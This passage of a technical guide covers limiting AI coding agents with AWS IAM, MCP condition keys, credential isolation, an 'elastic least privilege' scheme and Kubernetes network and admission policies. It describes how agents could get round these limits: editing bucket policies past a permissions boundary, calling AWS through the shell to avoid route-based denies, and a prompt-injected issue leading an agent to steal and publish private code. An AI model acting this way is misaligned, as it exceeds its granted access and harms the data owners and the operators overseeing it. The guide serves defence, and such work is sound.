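  (identity ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organization) − explicit denies
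```

A missing boundary or session policy imposes no limit.

Resource policies complicate this. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* treats identity and resource policies in the same account as a union, so for most resources either can grant access. How far the other limits apply depends on whom the resource policy addresses. If a bucket policy grants access to the agent's role, the boundary and session policy still limit it. If it grants access to one particular session of that role, they don't. They also don't apply if the bucket policy addresses everyone and uses a condition to select the role. For these cases the rule becomes:

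```
effective permissions =
  organization ∩ (direct grants ∪ ((identity ∪ role grants) ∩ boundary ∩ session))
  − explicit denies
```

Here "role grants" come from resource policies that address the role, and "direct grants" come from resource policies that bypass the boundary and session policy. Role trust policies and encryption key policies are stricter, because they must explicitly allow the principal even if an identity policy already does. When a resource belongs to another account, both accounts generally have to allow the request.

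An agent that can edit bucket policies can therefore give itself access that its permissions boundary was meant to prevent. Agents should not have permission to edit resource policies, and an explicit deny should cover anything that must never happen. The safest place for that deny is an organization policy, which an administrator of the agent's account can't edit. Service control policies apply only to an organization's member accounts, though, so agents should not run in the organization's management account.

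### The staging repair as a policy

For its cloud work, the agent in the staging repair needs to list the settings bucket and read checkout's files. An identity policy for that could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-settings"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
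      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-settings/checkout/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose the organization policies allow everything they don't deny, the bucket has no policy, and a boundary limits the role to reading from storage. The agent is supposed to list the bucket to find the new file name, but it then also tries to rename the file back, which it should not do. In an ordinary S3 bucket (S3 is AWS's storage service), renaming a file means writing a copy under the other name and deleting the original, so the agent first needs permission to write.

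| Check | List the bucket | Write a copy under the old name |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit deny | None | None |
| Organization policies | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bucket policy | None | None |
| Identity policy | Allowed | Not allowed, so AWS refuses |
| Permissions boundary | Allowed | Not reached |
| Session policy | None | Not reached |

If a colleague later attaches a broad storage policy to the role to unblock another job, the write passes the identity check but fails at the boundary. The policy needs no deny statement for any of this, but it does let the agent read every checkout setting, including any password someone has left in the files.

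### Two keys that mark a route

Many teams will keep using one role for the developer and the agent, but AWS offers a way to treat their requests differently. AWS hosts several MCP servers that forward an agent's requests to other AWS services with the caller's credentials. The servers add two condition keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the server's name, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. The caller can't forge either key because AWS adds them.

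The keys mark the route a request took, although AWS presents them as a way to separate AI-driven actions from human ones. A request sent through one of the servers gets the same mark whether a person or an agent sent it. Most coding agents also have a shell, and requests they make by running AWS's command-line program there get no mark. AWS acknowledges this limit in its guidance and recommends relying on the role's permissions, boundaries and organization policies for direct calls.

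The effect of a rule depends on how it handles a missing condition key. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an ordinary comparison is false when the key is missing, while a negated comparison, such as "not equal to", is true.

| Rule | Call through an AWS-run MCP server | Direct call without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Deny if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true | Refused | The rule doesn't apply and other policies decide |
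| Allow only if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true | Allowed, subject to other limits | Refused, unless another policy grants it |
| Deny if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is not the approved server | Refused, unless it came through the approved server | Refused |

If a team denies deletions only on marked calls, the agent can still delete through the shell. Allowing only marked calls blocks the shell too, as long as no other policy grants the same permission. An explicit deny on everything outside the approved route works even if another policy does grant it.

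Two of AWS's own examples show how easy it is to get this wrong. Both are meant to allow EKS operations only through the EKS server. The policy in AWS's post on IAM for the managed servers denies any request whose server name differs from the EKS server's. A missing name counts as different, so the policy also blocks every direct call, including the developer's own. The policy in the guidance on agent access adds a second condition, so it denies only requests that are also marked as coming through a managed server. It no longer blocks the developer's direct calls, but an agent's direct calls also succeed if another policy allows them. The stricter policy suits a role that only the agent uses, while the looser one avoids disruption on a shared role but gives less protection.

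AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about whether direct calls include the `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` key. The reference entry lists the key's value on direct calls as "false", but also lists the key as available only on calls from an MCP server. The guidance on agent access describes the key as absent from direct calls. A deny statement that tests for "true" works either way. A deny statement that tests for "false", to force all calls through the servers, does nothing if the key is absent. Using the `BoolIfExists` operator for that test covers both possibilities because it counts a missing key as a match.

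Even a strict rule about the route leaves the agent with a wide choice of actions. The general AWS MCP Server can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, so the role still has to set most of the limits. The route adds a reliable mark in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, but only if the team turns on logging for data events, the category in which AWS puts these calls.

A team that runs its own MCP server gets neither key. The team can have the server attach a session tag, a label that policies can check, when it assumes a role. But the server sets the tag itself, so the tag is only as trustworthy as the server's code. That code isn't very trustworthy if it runs on a laptop where the agent can edit files.

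The problem is more urgent for teams that adopted AWS's servers early, because their policies may use a separate set of actions, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. AWS warns in its troubleshooting page that rules based on these actions no longer have any effect, so a deny rule that used to block the servers no longer does. AWS recommends replacing it with a deny on all actions when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the policy's text hasn't changed, but a regular test with a request that should be denied would catch it.

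### Acting for a user

An agent with its own role can still become a confused deputy, using its permissions to do something for a user who isn't allowed to do it. Podala Narasimha proposes limiting each request to what both the user and the agent may do, using OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, part of a standard for letting programs act on users' behalf. The gateway in front of the tools exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent.

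The token carries the two identities, but the tool server still has to compare their permissions. Microsoft advises that every downstream service repeat the check on each call, because a service that relies on an earlier component to have done it becomes the least secure part of the system.

AWS services normally evaluate a role rather than a user's OAuth token. AWS suggests that a team's own MCP server could map the token to a role. The server could also attach a session policy containing only what the user may do. AWS would then allow only the actions that both the role and the session policy permit, so the server wouldn't need to work out the overlap. On Azure, agent identities support an on-behalf-of flow for the same purpose.

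None of this helps when an alert starts the agent, because there is no user whose permissions could limit it. The agent's own role has to be narrow enough by itself.

### Keeping secrets out of reach

Workload identity removes stored keys but doesn't put credentials out of the agent's reach. Any program in the workload can normally obtain them, including a script the agent has just written. Podala Narasimha's design therefore keeps credentials in the tool servers behind the gateway, and the agent can only send requests to those servers. Code that the agent generates runs in a separate sandbox without a service account token. The team has to configure this explicitly, because Kubernetes gives workloads a token by default.

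The agent can still misuse any operation the tool server offers. But it can't print a credential into a log or use it for any other operation, and the credential never enters the model's context. The same arrangement works for secrets that have no short-lived form, such as the password to an old database. The team can keep these in a store that only the tool server can read.

This also makes the tool server a more attractive target. AWS warns that a compromised server, or a compromised library inside it, could use its existing permissions to read sensitive data and copy it elsewhere. Giving each kind of tool server its own narrow role limits how much one compromise exposes.

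### Permissions for one task

Most agents do more than one kind of job, and a role that covers all of them gives each job more access than it needs. Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and using different roles for reading and writing. The agent keeps the same identity and receives extra permissions that expire automatically, because temporary access with no set expiry becomes permanent in practice. If restoring the old file name turned out to be the right repair, a person could grant the agent write access to that file for twenty minutes.

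AWS's session policies can narrow permissions even further, for a single tool call. In AWS's example, an agent's code takes on a broad role but attaches a read-only session policy, so the resulting credentials can only read. But the agent's own code requests this restriction, so if the model can also run commands in the same container, those commands may be able to bypass it by using the broader credentials. A separate tool server should hold the broad role and request the narrow session instead. A ready-made coding agent such as Claude Code doesn't let the team add session policies to its calls, so AWS recommends setting up narrow roles, permissions boundaries and organization policies before the agent starts.

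*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) collects some evidence on how much excess privilege there is to remove. In a 2023 Microsoft report, cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure predates most coding agents, and Microsoft sells products for managing identities. Some of the unused permissions may also exist for emergencies. A 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues is more directly relevant. It tested 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios, and six of them chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

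Microsoft adds that permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read private files and also post to a public repository can publish the files. AWS evaluates each request against the current policies and context, without a general record of what the session has already read, so an ordinary IAM policy can't easily forbid reading private files and then posting publicly.

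### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that keeps such a record and charges the agent for holding permissions. The agent starts with a small baseline of free permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy. A security team sets a ceiling, which lists combinations of permissions that no session may ever hold. In their example, a session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally or change state. The ceiling applies to everything the session has held since it began, because information stays in the model's context after the permission to read it has gone.

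Between the baseline and the ceiling, the agent borrows permissions at a price:

```
cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

The sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has already reached, so *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows with recent requests, so requests made in a burst count for more. Every loan expires, within 60 minutes for a read or 20 minutes for a write.

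The agent's permissions draw on a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the credential issuer revokes every permission above the baseline. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before it chooses, and it can return a permission early to use less.

The worked example has a budget of 600 units that refills at five per minute. A coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then adds write access for another six minutes at a combined 14 units per minute, and uses 93 units in all. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

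In a second task, a hidden instruction in a public issue tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository per minute, and by the eighth, the rate charged to its budget has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. The ceiling blocks its attempt to publish. The agent's budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the issuer sends the owner a single combined request for a decision, which grows to cover 22 repositories. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

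These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the mechanism visible. Parkinson and colleagues report no empirical results and leave open whether a real agent would respond to the prices. The limits hold either way, because the issuer enforces the ceiling and the budget. For instance, starting from a full budget, the agent could hold at most the equivalent of 15 read permissions for a whole hour unless the owner approved more.

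This limits how long the agent holds access, but not necessarily the harm it can do. In the simulation, the agent had access to each of the eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read them. The ceiling stopped the theft, while the budget mostly made the attempt easier to notice. Parkinson and colleagues note that in the real attack behind this example, a token limited to reading the one relevant repository would have been enough.

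The ceiling could also block legitimate work. In the staging repair, the crash log is untrusted input and updating the Deployment changes state. If the settings bucket also counts as sensitive, the system would refuse the correct repair. The paper's solution is to have the owner approve that one action, or have a trusted component pass cleaned information to a new session.

The guarantees hold only if the labels are correct, the baseline itself respects the ceiling, credentials expire or stop working on time, and every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues consider the last assumption the most demanding, and a single old token inside a tool server is enough to break it.

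### Valid mistakes and forgotten keys

Even precise IAM policies can't stop an agent from using its permissions unwisely. Narrower permissions limit the harmful mistakes it can make, but someone still has to review the changes that could do harm or be able to undo them.

IAM also can't limit what a token for another service allows. If an old configuration file in the repository contains a token for an outside hosting company, the agent can read the file and send the token straight to that company. The request never reaches AWS, so the team's IAM policies don't apply to it. The accident at the software company PocketOS involved a token of this kind. The team can search for such tokens, revoke them and ask the other provider for ones with narrower permissions. It can also block the agent's workload from connecting to that provider, which protects against tokens that nobody has found yet.

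## Network policy: where the agent can connect

Besides guarding against forgotten tokens, limits on outgoing connections stop an attacker from collecting stolen data or taking remote control of the machine. For this reason, NVIDIA considers them one of three mandatory controls for coding agents. The operating-system sandbox has to apply these limits on a laptop, but network policy can apply them in a Kubernetes cluster.

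Network policies apply to pods, the smallest units that Kubernetes runs. A pod consists of one or more containers that share a network address. The agent in the staging repair runs in one pod, and each copy of checkout runs in its own pod.

### From open traffic to default deny

A new pod can connect to anything it can find. As Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains, this changes once a NetworkPolicy selects the pod. A NetworkPolicy belongs to one namespace and selects pods there by their labels, which are short tags such as `app: checkout`. If any policy for outgoing traffic selects a pod, that pod can make only the connections that some policy allows. A policy that selects every pod and allows nothing therefore cuts off the whole namespace:

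```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

The empty `podSelector` matches every pod. Without the `policyTypes` lines, Kubernetes would apply a policy with no egress rules to incoming traffic only, leaving outgoing connections open. The policy also blocks DNS, which translates names such as `example.com` into addresses, so very little works until another policy allows lookups.

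Further NetworkPolicies can only add permissions. If one allows DNS and another allows the gateway, the pod can reach both, and the order makes no difference. Red Hat gives the example of one policy that accepts traffic on port 8080 from everywhere and another that accepts it from a single namespace. The pod still accepts it from everywhere, so the only way to restrict the traffic is to find and edit the looser policy.

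Red Hat also showed what a pod can reach without default deny. Its engineers started a pod with a generic label in a namespace where only the application and its database had policies. The new pod was blocked only from the database. It could reach a store of secrets in another namespace, a security console and the public internet.

Because the permissions in NetworkPolicies add up, anyone who can create these policies in the agent's namespace can undo the default deny by adding one that allows every destination. The agent's service account should not have that permission. A policy for pods labelled `agent` stops applying to a pod that loses the label. If a default deny covers every pod, that pod just loses the connections the policy allowed. The agent can still update checkout's Deployment, though, and any program that Deployment runs gets checkout's network access rather than the agent's.

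### Policies that nothing enforces

The Kubernetes API server stores a NetworkPolicy, but the network plugin, the component that connects pods to the network, has to filter the traffic. Kubernetes accepts the policy even if the plugin doesn't support it, so a team can write a correct policy, see it listed in the cluster and have no protection. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, its clusters up to version 1.29 use Flannel by default, which doesn't support network policies, while newer clusters use Cilium, which does. EKS Auto Mode, in which AWS also manages the cluster's machines, supports policies only after someone enables the network policy controller, according to AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode*.

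A plugin that supports policies may still leave gaps:

- Most plugins ignore policies for pods that use the network address of their node, the machine they run on. Agents should not run in such pods.
- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected at first, so the policy should exist before the agent does.
- A connection that is already open may survive a stricter policy. Restarting the pod closes it.
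- On EKS, AWS's plugin does not cover Windows nodes or Fargate, AWS's service for running pods without managing machines. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* also excludes standalone pods, meaning those that no controller owns. A harness that creates a bare pod for each session would run its agents with no network limits at all.

### Rules that a namespace owner cannot override

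A NetworkPolicy covers one namespace, so a cluster with 20 namespaces needs 20 default-deny policies. If the team forgets one, that namespace stays open. Cluster-wide policies avoid this, but the standard for them is not yet stable. The Kubernetes working group merged two experimental types, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, into ClusterNetworkPolicy (Kubernetes Network Policy API, *API update for v1alpha2*, 2025). Seetharaman (2026) announced its release in June, in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*. It is an alpha version, and the group hopes to reach beta around the KubeCon North America conference later this year.

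A ClusterNetworkPolicy belongs to one of two tiers. The plugin checks the Admin tier first, where a rule can deny a connection, accept it or pass the decision to the namespace's own policies. A denial or acceptance is final. The plugin checks the Baseline tier last, which sets defaults that a namespace can override. For the staging cluster, the platform team could use the Admin tier to deny connections from the agent's namespace to the payments database, and no policy in that namespace could override the denial.

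A blanket denial belongs in the Baseline tier. Red Hat warns that in the Admin tier it would stop application teams from allowing connections they need. Broad allow rules in the Admin tier are also risky, because they can override a stricter policy on the agent. AWS's guide is inconsistent on this point, saying both that evaluation stops when an Admin rule allows a connection and that namespace policies can further restrict what Admin rules allow. Admin rules that pass the decision to the lower tiers avoid this ambiguity.

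AWS added the feature to EKS for new clusters in December 2025 (*Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies*, 2025). Google added it to GKE in preview in August (Mitchell, *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*, 2026). For AKS, Microsoft documents Cilium's own cluster-wide policy.

A team that uses several providers can't copy the files across unchanged. AWS's version has its own API name and calls the accepting action `Allow`, while the June release of the Kubernetes version renamed it `Accept`. The defaults may also differ. Google Cloud says that GKE allows a connection if no policy in any tier matches it. AWS lists a default deny as the last step but also says that pods start without restrictions. An explicit Baseline deny rule gives the same result on both.

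### Names instead of addresses

A standard NetworkPolicy identifies outside destinations by ranges of IP addresses. This works for an office database with a fixed address, but the addresses of cloud services change without notice. A narrow range therefore soon blocks the service, and widening it lets the agent connect to other people's servers. For this reason, Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* calls address rules a last resort.

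Name-based policies let the team write the service's name instead. On EKS Auto Mode they work like this:

1. The team lists the names that the pod may contact.
2. When a program in the pod looks up a name, a DNS proxy intercepts the lookup and refuses it if the name isn't on the list.
3. For a listed name, the proxy forwards the lookup to the cluster's DNS service, which returns the current addresses and how long they remain valid.
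4. The system records those addresses in a table in the node's kernel.
5. The kernel lets the pod connect only to recorded addresses that are still valid.

Name-based rules have the same weaknesses as address rules because the final check still compares addresses. The most serious weakness is that some services share addresses. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that a pod allowed to reach `compute.googleapis.com` can also reach Google's other APIs, which use the same address range. Many websites behind the same content delivery network also share addresses. For cloud services, Podala Narasimha recommends a private connection, such as AWS PrivateLink, which gives the service a private address in the team's own network.

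Name-based rules also depend on correct DNS answers. If the agent could choose its own DNS server, that server could return any address for a permitted name. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* therefore advises intercepting only lookups sent to the cluster's own DNS service. GKE ignores answers from any other server.

### A policy for the repair agent

The following policy allows the repair agent to look up two DNS names, call its tools through the gateway and send requests to a model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service. It adapts Podala Narasimha's design and uses the fields in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*.

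```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  namespace: agents
  name: repair-agent-egress
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: repair-agent
  egress:
  # Look up these two names and no others
  - toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "53"
        protocol: ANY
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: agentgateway.agentgateway-system.svc.cluster.local
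        - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
    toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
  # Call tools through the gateway
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": agentgateway-system
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "8080"
        protocol: TCP
  # Send requests to the model
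  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

The model's domain name appears twice because the policy has to allow both the DNS lookup and the connection. The `dns` section also makes Cilium inspect the DNS responses. Microsoft explains that without this section, Cilium allows the lookup but blocks the connection because it has no record of which IP addresses belong to the name.

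| Attempt from the agent's pod | Result |
|---|---|
| Call a tool through the gateway | Allowed |
| Send a request to the model | Allowed |
| Read the settings bucket directly | Refused at the lookup |
| Use a forgotten token at a hosting company | Refused at the lookup |
| Connect to an outside address without a lookup | Refused at the connection |
| Call the Kubernetes API server directly | Refused |

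Every step of the repair now goes through the gateway. Tool servers behind it read the crash log, list the bucket and submit the corrected Deployment, and each server needs its own network policy. If the agent signs its own requests to Bedrock with a role from the Security Token Service, the agent's policy must also allow that service's domain name.

Podala Narasimha's version lets the agent look up any name. This is convenient, but a lookup can carry data out of the cluster, because the name in it goes to outside DNS servers. Allowing only listed names closes that channel, but the list needs some maintenance. On AKS, a team needs to adapt the policy because Microsoft requires a `matchPattern` in the DNS rule, rejects a bare `*` and doesn't support Kubernetes service names. Alpine Linux containers on AKS may also fail to resolve permitted names unless the policy lists extra patterns.

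### EKS, AKS and GKE compared

| | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-based policy | `ApplicationNetworkPolicy` | `CiliumNetworkPolicy` | `FQDNNetworkPolicy` |
| Requirement | Nodes launched by EKS Auto Mode | Azure's Cilium-based networking and a paid add-on | GKE Dataplane V2 |
| Lookups of unlisted names | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Main documented limit | No effect on other nodes | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second | 50 addresses per policy |

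In December 2025, AWS added network policies based on domain names to EKS, but only for nodes that Auto Mode launches. Podala Narasimha's statement that EKS has no such policies of its own is therefore true only of other nodes. In a cluster with both kinds of node, a policy of this type restricts an agent only when the agent runs on an Auto Mode node. The team should either keep agents on Auto Mode nodes or use Cilium or an egress proxy for agents that run elsewhere.

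Podala Narasimha also describes GKE's cap as 50 addresses per name. According to Google's documentation, the cap is 50 addresses for a whole policy, with a separate quota of 100 per host name. A coding agent's policy that lists a package registry, a code host and several documentation sites could easily reach the policy-wide limit.

Microsoft warns that "FQDN pods" (fully qualified domain name pods) may slow down when they handle more than 1,000 requests per second. It doesn't specify whether this means lookups or all traffic, so the warning is less precise than the paper suggests. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model is unlikely to get near that rate, but a load test it starts might.

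GKE's policy doesn't restrict DNS lookups, so a team using GKE needs a separate DNS filter to stop lookups from carrying data out. On AWS, Route 53 DNS Firewall can filter lookups for an entire private network. It can block a name that the cluster's policy allows, and because it sits outside the cluster, permissions inside the cluster aren't enough to change it.

Wildcards cause confusion on every provider. On GKE, `*.company.com` matches `api.company.com` but not `company.com` or `eu.api.company.com`. AWS recommends exact names where possible, because a pattern such as `*.amazonaws.com` allows access to a huge range of services.

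### Egress proxies

An egress proxy is a server that makes outside connections on behalf of other programs. The agent's network policy allows connections to the proxy and no other outside destination, so a program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect to anything outside.

For an encrypted web request, the program gives the proxy the site's name, so the proxy can check it instead of inferring it from an IP address. But unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can't verify that the request inside is for the same site. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also check the full web address and the type of request, so it could allow downloads while refusing uploads. However, it then has access to every password and token sent through it, which makes it an attractive target.

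A proxy can apply different rules to different callers. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* describes limiting requests by the application making them, its team's namespace and the destination's domain. An agent and a payment service can then use the same proxy with different lists of permitted sites.

Podala Narasimha gives sandboxes for generated code no outside access by default. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve it and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it. NVIDIA suggests asking the user about any destination that isn't on the allowlist, and keeping a company-wide blocklist that users can't override. As with other approval prompts, asking the user works only if the allowlist already covers routine traffic.

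### Packages, repositories and documentation

Coding agents need more internet access than most workloads because they download packages, clone repositories and read documentation. Podala Narasimha concedes that a default-deny policy breaks tools that fetch documentation.

Adding all the public sites to the list would fix this, but many of them also accept uploads. A code host, for example, stores repositories for anyone who opens an account. If the policy allows the host so that the agent can fetch the team's code, the agent can also send that code to a stranger's repository, provided it has a credential for one. A name-based rule can't distinguish two repositories on the same host.

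A read-only mirror is a better way to provide packages. It is an internal server with copies of the packages the team uses. The agent can download from the mirror but can't upload to it, and only the mirror contacts the public registry. Some mirrors fetch missing packages on request, so the requested name still reaches the public registry and can carry a little data. A mirror that fetches only packages on an approved list avoids this.

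Repositories need a different arrangement because the agent has to push its changes to them. A tool server can hold a credential for the one repository involved and push on the agent's behalf. For documentation, the team can keep local copies for the libraries it uses, or offer a tool that fetches pages from a few listed sites. Read-only access limits where data can go, but a copied page can still contain an injected instruction.

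These restrictions slow the work down. Suppose the checkout repair needs a newer storage library that the mirror doesn't have. The download fails, and the agent may mistake the failure for a bug in the build and start changing code that works. It may also write its own replacement for the library, which somebody then has to maintain. In the ActPlane tests, agents went back to following the rules far more often when a refusal came with an explanation. A network policy that silently drops a connection gives no explanation, but a proxy or mirror can return a message with the rule and instructions for requesting an exception. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that each layer makes the agent less useful but doesn't measure by how much.

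### Testing that a policy is in force

Teams usually notice within minutes when a policy blocks too much. For example, the DNS service on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, listens on port 5353 by default, so a policy that allows only port 53 breaks every lookup. When a policy blocks too little, nothing visibly fails. Red Hat warns that a mistake in a deployment template can leave a policy out without causing an error. On EKS, the cluster accepts an `ApplicationNetworkPolicy` and a `NetworkPolicy` with the same name in the same namespace, even though the two can interfere with each other.

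The only reliable check is to attempt connections in the running cluster. Microsoft's example does this from a pod that the policy selects, first to a permitted name and then to a forbidden one, while someone watches Cilium's record of dropped traffic. For the repair agent, a fuller test would be:

1. Start a test pod exactly as the harness starts the agent, with the same labels, namespace and type of node.
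2. Connect to the gateway and the model endpoint, which should both work.
3. Try an unlisted site by name and an outside server by address, which should both fail.
4. Repeat the third step from a pod that has no restrictions. If the connections fail there too, the policy may not be what stopped them.
5. Find the refusals in the plugin's logs.

The first step would reveal the problem with standalone pods on EKS, which a test from an ordinary Deployment would miss. The NetworkPolicy standard doesn't include logging, so the last step depends on the provider. GKE can record every connection that a policy allows or denies, and if a cluster-wide policy denied the connection, the record includes that policy's name. On EKS the Linux kernel enforces the rules through eBPF programs attached to each pod's network interface, and AWS warns that conventional troubleshooting tools may not show what these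 programs do.

Red Hat also restarts important pods during its tests, because a service may keep working on old connections and fail only when it must open new ones. AWS recommends automating the tests so that they run with every change. It also makes sense to run them after upgrading the cluster or its plugin, since either upgrade can change how the policy is enforced even if its text stays the same.

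Coding agents can help with this work. Red Hat has published instructions that guide an agent through listing a namespace's connections, drafting policies and testing them on a live cluster. In its demonstration, the agent found that the only existing policy covered incoming traffic to one of the three workloads. But an agent needs write permission to apply network policies, and an agent constrained by those policies must not have it. Such an agent can still draft policies for its own namespace, as long as a person or a separate system reviews and applies them.

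### What a permitted connection can carry

Podala Narasimha considers network policy the most direct way to stop an agent from sending out sensitive data after it has read both that data and untrusted content. The protection is only partial, because the agent can still send data to any destination it is allowed to contact.

The model endpoint is the hardest case because a hosted model has to receive everything in the agent's context. Contracts can limit what the provider does with the data, and tools that remove passwords and personal details from logs can reduce how much the provider receives.

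Model providers and storage services serve many customers from the same addresses. If the agent obtained a credential for someone else's account, a policy based on names or addresses would treat a connection to that account like any other. A gateway that replaces the agent's credential with the organisation's own prevents this for connections to the model provider. For Google's services, VPC Service Controls set a perimeter that limits where data can go even when the caller has valid credentials.

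The network layer also can't filter authorised calls by what they will do. In the staging repair, the agent requests the crash log over its connection to the gateway, and it would use the same connection to request that checkout be scaled to zero. The tool server then sends either request to the API server over another permitted connection. Only a control that inspects the request itself can allow the first and refuse the second.

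## Admission control: what the agent can change in a cluster

In a Kubernetes cluster, admission control applies only to requests that change something. It checks an agent's request to scale the checkout service to zero, but not its request to read the crash log.

### From request to stored object

Suppose for now that the agent submits the corrected Deployment directly, under a service account called `repair-agent` in the `agents` namespace. The API server handles the change in six steps:

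1. Authentication: it verifies the agent's token and derives the username `system:serviceaccount:agents:repair-agent`.
2. Authorization: it checks whether RBAC lets that account change this Deployment.
3. Mutating admission: admission controllers may alter the object, for example by adding a label or a default memory limit.
4. Schema validation: it checks that the result is a well-formed Deployment, with a number where the replica count (the number of running copies) belongs.
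5. Validating admission: policies, and then webhooks, accept or refuse the object but cannot alter it.
6. Storage: it writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database.

A refusal at any step ends the request and returns an error. Rules that restrict an agent belong in the fifth step, where validating webhooks run. Kubernetes' *extensible admission controllers* explains that only validating webhooks are certain to receive the final object, since one mutating webhook may change it after another has checked it.

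Refusing an agent's change with a clear message is more useful than silently correcting it in the third step, because the agent can act on the message. Kubernetes warns that mutation can confuse users and break automated control loops, because the object they read back differs from the one they sent. A coding agent could mistake that difference for a failed update and keep resubmitting the change.

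### What RBAC can and cannot express

This Role gives the agent what it needs for the staging repair:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: staging
  name: checkout-repair
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
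```

The agent can read logs in one namespace and change one Deployment. It needs permission to patch that Deployment to correct the file name, and RBAC can't limit the permission to particular fields or values. The agent can therefore also change the replica count, even though this Role doesn't grant access to the scale subresource, the separate Kubernetes endpoint for changing only that count.

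RBAC rules can only grant permissions, so a narrow Role cannot limit what a second, broader Role grants. Podala Narasimha recommends namespaced Roles for agents, with no permission to run commands in other pods, read secrets, issue service account tokens or edit RBAC itself. Each of these permissions gives an agent a direct way to gain more privileges. He also says RBAC cannot protect the control-plane namespaces while allowing edits elsewhere. That is true of a single cluster-wide grant, but a team can do both by creating a Role in each permitted namespace.

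### Webhooks and policies inside the API server

A team can check an object's content in two ways. With an admission webhook, the API server sends the proposed change to an external service and waits for its decision. With a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, the API server evaluates the rule itself, written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-3488* proposed these policies to reduce the infrastructure that custom rules require. These policies have been stable since Kubernetes 1.30.

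| | Admission webhook | ValidatingAdmissionPolicy |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | A network call for each matching request | Evaluation within the API server's process |
| Data | The request, and anything the service can look up | The old and new objects, the caller, the namespace, the caller's permissions and parameter objects in the cluster |
| Availability | Needs the service, its network and its certificates to work | Needs only the API server |
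| If the check fails to run | Refuses or allows the change, as configured | Refuses or allows the change, as configured |

A webhook adds latency to every request it matches. This hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for each model response, but it slows down other users if the webhook matches their requests too. A CEL policy can forbid scaling to zero because the request contains all the information the rule needs. A rule that depends on an open change ticket needs a webhook, unless something copies the ticket's status into the cluster.

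The `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the check itself fails. `Fail`, the default for a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, rejects the change, while `Ignore` lets it continue. Rules for agents should use `Fail`, since the worst result is usually an agent that can't make changes for a while. But a webhook that uses `Fail` for every caller can block all changes to the cluster, including the one that would repair the webhook. Restricting the webhook to agents' requests avoids this. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* describes a worse case, in which a webhook that intercepts the cluster's own authentication and authorization checks can lock everyone out. Kubernetes 1.37 no longer sends those checks to webhooks by default.

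Some mistakes leave a policy in place but without effect. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a policy has no effect until a separate object, called a binding, activates it. The binding also sets the response to a violation. `Deny` refuses the request, while `Warn` and `Audit` only report it. If an expression contains a misspelled field name, the API server may still accept the policy and record a warning in its status. If the policy also uses `Ignore`, the API server ignores the resulting error and lets every matching request through. As with network policies, the team should test the policy by sending a request that it ought to refuse.

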